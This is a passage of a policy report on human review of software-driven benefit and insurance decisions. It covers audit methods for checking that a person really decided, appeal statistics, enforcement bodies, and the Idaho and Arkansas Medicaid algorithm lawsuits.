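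A state examiner ordinarily needs a medical or psychological consultant to complete the medical part of a decision. In 2010 the Social Security Administration let examiners approve fast-track claims without one. Courthouse News' *Planned Rules May Speed Disability Decisions* reports that the agency wanted quicker approvals and more consultant time for complex cases. This is the same argument about staff time, applied to doctors. The authority ended in 2018 after Congress changed the law, as the agency's *Extension of the Expiration Date for State Disability Examiner Authority* (2016) explains.

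In January 2025, with more than 1.12 million claims waiting and too few consultants, the agency brought back a broader version for two years. Under the Social Security Administration's *Temporary Instructions*, examiners with at least a year's experience of deciding adult claims may approve such claims alone if the disability is physical. The approval must be "fully favorable", so an examiner who thinks the disability began later than the earliest possible date, which could reduce the claimant's back pay, must involve a consultant. The backlog had fallen to 911,000 by the end of September 2026, though it had grown over the summer, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). The published figures do not show how much the change contributed to the fall.

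VA could copy this arrangement by having software pick out the strongest claims and a rater approve them quickly. Any refusal or partial approval would need a more senior person. This would save less time than automatic approval, but the rater could still notice that a death certificate named the wrong disease.

### When a rule for refusals is enough

A law can safely require a person to decide only refusals if it defines a refusal broadly enough. The definition should cover any result that gives the applicant less than the law might allow, including a low rating or a late start date. It should also cover terminations over missing paperwork and requests that go unanswered past a deadline.

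Automatic approvals should depend on facts that software can check against reliable records, such as wages, rather than on judgments such as how badly back pain limits someone's work. Germany's general rule similarly does not let software decide alone where an official has discretion. The agency should also recheck a random sample of approvals, and stop automatic approval if the error rate passes a limit set in advance. If it finds a mistake, it should stop the payments but not reclaim money from someone who applied honestly. The staff time that software saves has to go to the claims it did not approve, or other applicants lose the main benefit.

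Hale's request could meet these conditions if Medicare's coverage criteria for his operation are specific enough for software to check. An approval gives him the whole operation, and Medicare pays for it once. Cole's claim is different because VA presumes that a veteran wants the highest rating available unless she says otherwise. Any rating below the highest would therefore count as a partial refusal and need a person. For disability ratings, a carefully written rule about refusals would cover nearly as many decisions as Gosar's amendment.

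## How can anyone check that a person really decided?

An auditor can't observe a reviewer's thinking and so has to rely on indirect evidence. The most direct test is to give reviewers files with known errors and count how many they catch. An office's own records rarely prove that someone read a file, though they can show that nobody did. Appeal statistics are the most familiar, but they are a poor guide because few people appeal.

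### The office's own records

The program that displays a file can usually log which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. Such a log would show that Dr. Patel, who refused Robert Hale's operation after reading only the summary, never opened page 41. A very short time, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, is strong evidence that nobody read the file. A long time is much weaker evidence that someone did, because Patel could open the file and leave his desk, and he might do so if he knew that the regulator expected ten minutes.

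Average review times can also mislead. A company that spent one minute on half its files and 19 minutes on the other half would report an average of ten minutes. An auditor should therefore ask for the time spent on each file, with refusals listed separately from approvals.

A low override rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are passive. Comparing reviewers can help show which. Suppose the company assigns files at random, and Patel and Dr. Marsh each receive 200 that the software recommends refusing. If Marsh rejects 24 of those recommendations and Patel rejects two, differences between the files are unlikely to explain the gap. Either Marsh is overturning correct refusals or Patel is approving wrong ones, and an auditor can reread the files to find out. The comparison fails if both reviewers are passive, because their rates will then match. A company could also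 make its override rate look acceptable by having reviewers overturn a few trivial recommendations.

An auditor can also check whether the written reasons for a decision mention any fact missing from the software's summary. If 80 of 100 refusals mention none, the reviewers were probably working from the summary alone. But a refusal that mentions such a fact is weak evidence that the reviewer read the file if a language model with access to the whole file drafted it.

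### Testing the reviewers

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the same case from the original records, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first decision. People disagree even without software, so the auditor needs two blind reviewers for at least some files to measure how often. If the two reviewers disagree with each other in 14% of cases and with the signed decisions in 15%, the signed decisions look like ordinary human judgments. If they disagree with the signed decisions in 30% of cases instead, something else is influencing those decisions.

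Blind review checks the first reviewer's decision, but not how they reached it. Patel's refusal of Hale's request was probably correct, so a careful second reviewer would agree with it, and the audit would not reveal that Patel had not read the file.

Planted errors better test whether a reviewer would have decided differently if the case had called for it. An agency could take 50 old files with settled answers, alter each summary so that it omits or misstates an important fact, and mix them into the ordinary work. If reviewers caught 15, their catch rate would be 30%, although with only 50 files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The agency should also add some unaltered files, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

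Reviewers may recognise the test files, perhaps because the records stop two years ago, and take more care with them. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Someone has to intercept the test decisions before the agency sends a letter to a real person.

### Telling the applicant

An applicant who sees the facts behind a refusal can spot a missing one, such as the physiotherapist's note about Hale's knee. Disclosure can also cover every refusal, whereas an audit checks only a sample.

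A statement that the company "used AI" gives Hale nothing to correct. He needs the notice to include the facts that the reviewer relied on and the criterion that his request failed. Even then, disclosure works only for people who can understand the notice and respond to it, which many people who receive disability benefits cannot do without help.

### What 300 files can show

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests in a year, and an auditor picks 300 of the refusals at random. She decides in advance what counts as a defective review, such as one where the reviewer never opened the records the refusal depended on. She finds no defective reviews in the sample.

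If 1% of all the refusals were defective, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%. Dividing three by the number of files gives roughly the same limit for any clean sample, so 60 files would put the rate below about 5%, and 3,000 below about 0.1%.

The sample does not have to grow with the number of refusals, so she could learn nearly as much from 300 files about an insurer that refused a million requests. Reviewing 300 files at 30 minutes each would take 150 hours. But even if she found no defects, the true rate could be just below 1%, or almost 1,000 defective refusals among the 100,000. If she found three defects, her best estimate would be 1%, and the true rate could be as high as about 2.6% at the same level of confidence.

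The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses the files. If the insurer chooses them, a clean sample shows only that the insurer can find 300 good ones. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every defect. If she notices only half of them, a clean sample shows that the defect rate is below about 2%, not 1%.

A random sample can easily miss one bad reviewer. If a reviewer who never opens a file handles 0.5% of the refusals, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 300 refusals will include none of his. Time logs cover every reviewer, so an auditor could use them to find him and then read his files. Auditors need far fewer files to find a common problem, which is why VA's inspector general could find the faulty summaries by checking 60 blood-pressure claims.

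### Why appeals are a weak monitor

The latest national figures on appeals are for 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests made before treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills submitted after treatment to plans that individuals buy through the federal HealthCare.gov. The marketplace figures below are for bills from doctors and hospitals in the plans' networks.

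| | Medicare Advantage | HealthCare.gov plans |
|---|---|---|
| Refused wholly or partly | 4.1 million requests (7.7%) | About 85 million claims (19%) |
| Share of refusals appealed | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that changed the result | 80.7% | About a third |

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed roughly 380,000 refusals, about 9% of those they issued. If every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, about 9% of all refusals were wrong. If the others were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure is about 81%. Appeals alone cannot show the true error rate. Reversals are also hard to interpret because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied.

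People who appeal are atypical because they tend to have strong cases and be well enough to pursue them. They also have to know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that people appeal also varies between insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. An insurer could therefore have few reversals because it decides well or because its members rarely appeal. If appeals rise, refusals may have become worse, or doctors may have begun using AI to write appeals.

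The marketplace figures are even weaker evidence about rules on AI and medical judgment. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims concerned medical necessity. Many of the others were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and a rule like California's would not cover them.

Neither set of figures shows which refusals software recommended or how long anyone spent on them. An auditor can still get leads from appeals, for example if 40 reversals all involve a scan that the software overlooked. But somebody would have to sample the other 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals to learn about them.

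### Who can enforce the rule

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State insurance laws | State insurance regulators | Inspect insurers and penalise them | They cannot generally reach self-funded employer plans or Medicare |
| VA's practice of having a person decide | VA's inspector general | Examine files and publish the findings | The inspector general can recommend changes but not order them |
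| A spending ban such as Gosar's | Congress, with help from the GAO | Investigate, and cut or restrict funds | The agency is expected to report its own breach |
| WISeR's promise of a clinician | CMS | Audit companies, withhold payment or remove them | CMS would be policing its own pilot |
| Due process in public benefits | The person affected, in court | Obtain an order for proper notice or a hearing | Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the right binds only governments |
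| A private insurer's promise that doctors decide | The member, in court | Sue for breach of contract | The insurer can reword its documents |

State regulators are probably in the best position to check private insurers, because they can demand files and they receive data on refusals and appeals that the public cannot see. Yet no penalties appear to be public under California's SB 1120, which took effect almost two years ago, or under the newer laws that Texas, Arizona, Nebraska and Maryland passed in 2025. Insurers may be complying, or regulators may be settling complaints privately. Or nobody may have looked, since a signed refusal gives a regulator no obvious reason to investigate.

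As of March 2026, the federal government had not used the HealthCare.gov data it already holds to oversee insurers, according to KFF. CMS has begun a pilot to collect more detailed Medicare Advantage data by plan and type of service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Those data would help an auditor choose which plans and services to examine, but she would still have to read the files to check whether a person really decided.

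Lawsuits have forced states to disclose more about how their software works. In two of the most informative cases, both about Medicaid home care, a trained person met the applicant, and software then determined how much help the applicant would get.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor visits, talks to the person and usually a guardian or relative, looks at medical records and fills in a form of about six pages. Software then calculates the person's annual budget from the answers.

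In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho describes the calculation for one woman. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 when the assessor entered her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a final figure. The assessor could record that someone needed "total support" with using the toilet, but the software set how much that answer changed the figure.

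In 2011 the state sent out notices of reduced budgets. People who sued said they had lost as much as 42% of their benefits and that the state had kept its formula secret, according to Courthouse News. The lawsuit eventually revealed that officials had started building the tool with 3,512 records but could use only 733. Many of the rest had missing data or obvious mistakes, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The state estimated that the tool might give up to 15% of people too little, but it had never checked how many people actually received too little.

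Several people handled each case, but most of them could not correct the budget. The assessor did not set it. A state care manager reviewed each person's plan for spending the money, but the plan had to fit within the budget. A hearing officer could send a case back for reconsideration but could not raise the budget.

The state had once let people ask for a human reconsideration, which led to more money in 62% of cases. That figure has the same limitation as appeal statistics, but the state should still have tested the tool in response. Instead, it abolished reconsideration. That left an informal review by one of two managers, who could add money only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined that phrase, and people who lost did not learn why.

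Many participants could not get even that review. Penny Klossner, who helped people in the programme arrange services, told the court that none of her clients could appeal without help and that most could not read the notice. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. A few points in the assessor's scoring booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing, partly because a publisher owned the copyright.

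In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts, because the state's notices did not explain why budgets had fallen. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) notes that the Medicaid Act also requires a notice to give reasons. The next year the district court held that the tool was so unreliable that it took away people's benefits arbitrarily, violating due process. It told the state to test the tool regularly, define "health and safety", explain its refusals and let people use the relevant parts of the booklet. Before confirming a cut, the state also had to make sure that a competent person had agreed to help the participant.

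The court called for a better formula and an appeal that could correct the formula's mistakes, but it did not require a person to set the budgets. The parties settled in 2016, but the state had still not introduced a fair new system, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which represents the plaintiffs' side. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed up the work.

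### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas used to let a nurse decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received each week. In January 2016 it gave that decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into 23 groups with a fixed number of hours for each. A nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions but no longer set the hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who sued.

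Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours (*Elder v. Gillespie*, US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 2022). Those who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43% (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia). Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) describes clients who went without meals and sat in their own waste because nobody was there to help. Some others gained hours, and the state did not publish the size of the gains or losses, so the total effect is unclear.

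Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas. During a federal trial, the state's software and the algorithm's founder reached different results for the same client. A nurse could not have overruled a result she thought was wrong. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that the federal Medicaid agency, in an email filed in court, told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". The agency considered professional discretion too subjective. This concern was reasonable, because two nurses might give similar people different hours, but the agency's position also prevented nurses from correcting obvious mistakes.

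The courts dealt more with explanation and procedure than with the quality of the algorithm. In November 2016, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* that the state's notices were inadequate, but rejected a claim that its standards were too unclear. New notices had to explain each cut in plain terms and refer to the person's health conditions.

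The separate state case, *Ledgerwood*, concerned how Arkansas had adopted the algorithm. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs' hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, a judge ruled in May 2018 that the public notice of the new rule had not properly described the change, and he barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule correctly. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that a week later the judge held the department in contempt for defying that order.

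This ruling gave the public a chance to object but did not require the state to heed the objections. A legislative panel approved the rule even though its chairman said the algorithm was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. In 2019 the state introduced a different assessment, in which a contractor's nurse asks the questions and another algorithm sorts people into tiers.

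A sole-basis rule might not have prevented the cuts in either state, because officials could have argued that each result also rested on the assessor's or nurse's answers. A rule reserving the decision for a person would have helped only if that person could change the number of hours or the budget.

### The limits of going to court

Few people who lose benefits can pay for lawsuits like these. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Idaho received about $400,000 in interim fees for four years' work. In the Arkansas federal case, Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in fees, and the judge awarded half, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. If the plaintiffs lose, their lawyers normally recover nothing.

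An agency can also fail to honor a legal right in practice. Three people sued Arkansas over the new system because the state had cut or ended their care even though they had asked to keep it until a hearing, as Medicaid rules allow. The state said this was a mistake and restored the care after they sued or a lawyer contacted it. By then they had gone two or three months without services. In 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit let their case proceed, partly because the state would reassess them every year under the same system. The court did not decide whether their wider allegations were true.

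In August 2025, however, the same court ruled against Gillian Filyaw, a Nebraska woman who said that the notice ending her Medicaid coverage violated due process. It held that the state's immunity barred her suit because she had not alleged a continuing violation of the law, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. According to her petition to the US Supreme Court, *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026), six federal appeals courts support her position on the question and two oppose it. Under the ruling against her, someone who has already lost coverage may be unable to sue in federal court to get it back, even if the state never properly explained why it ended.
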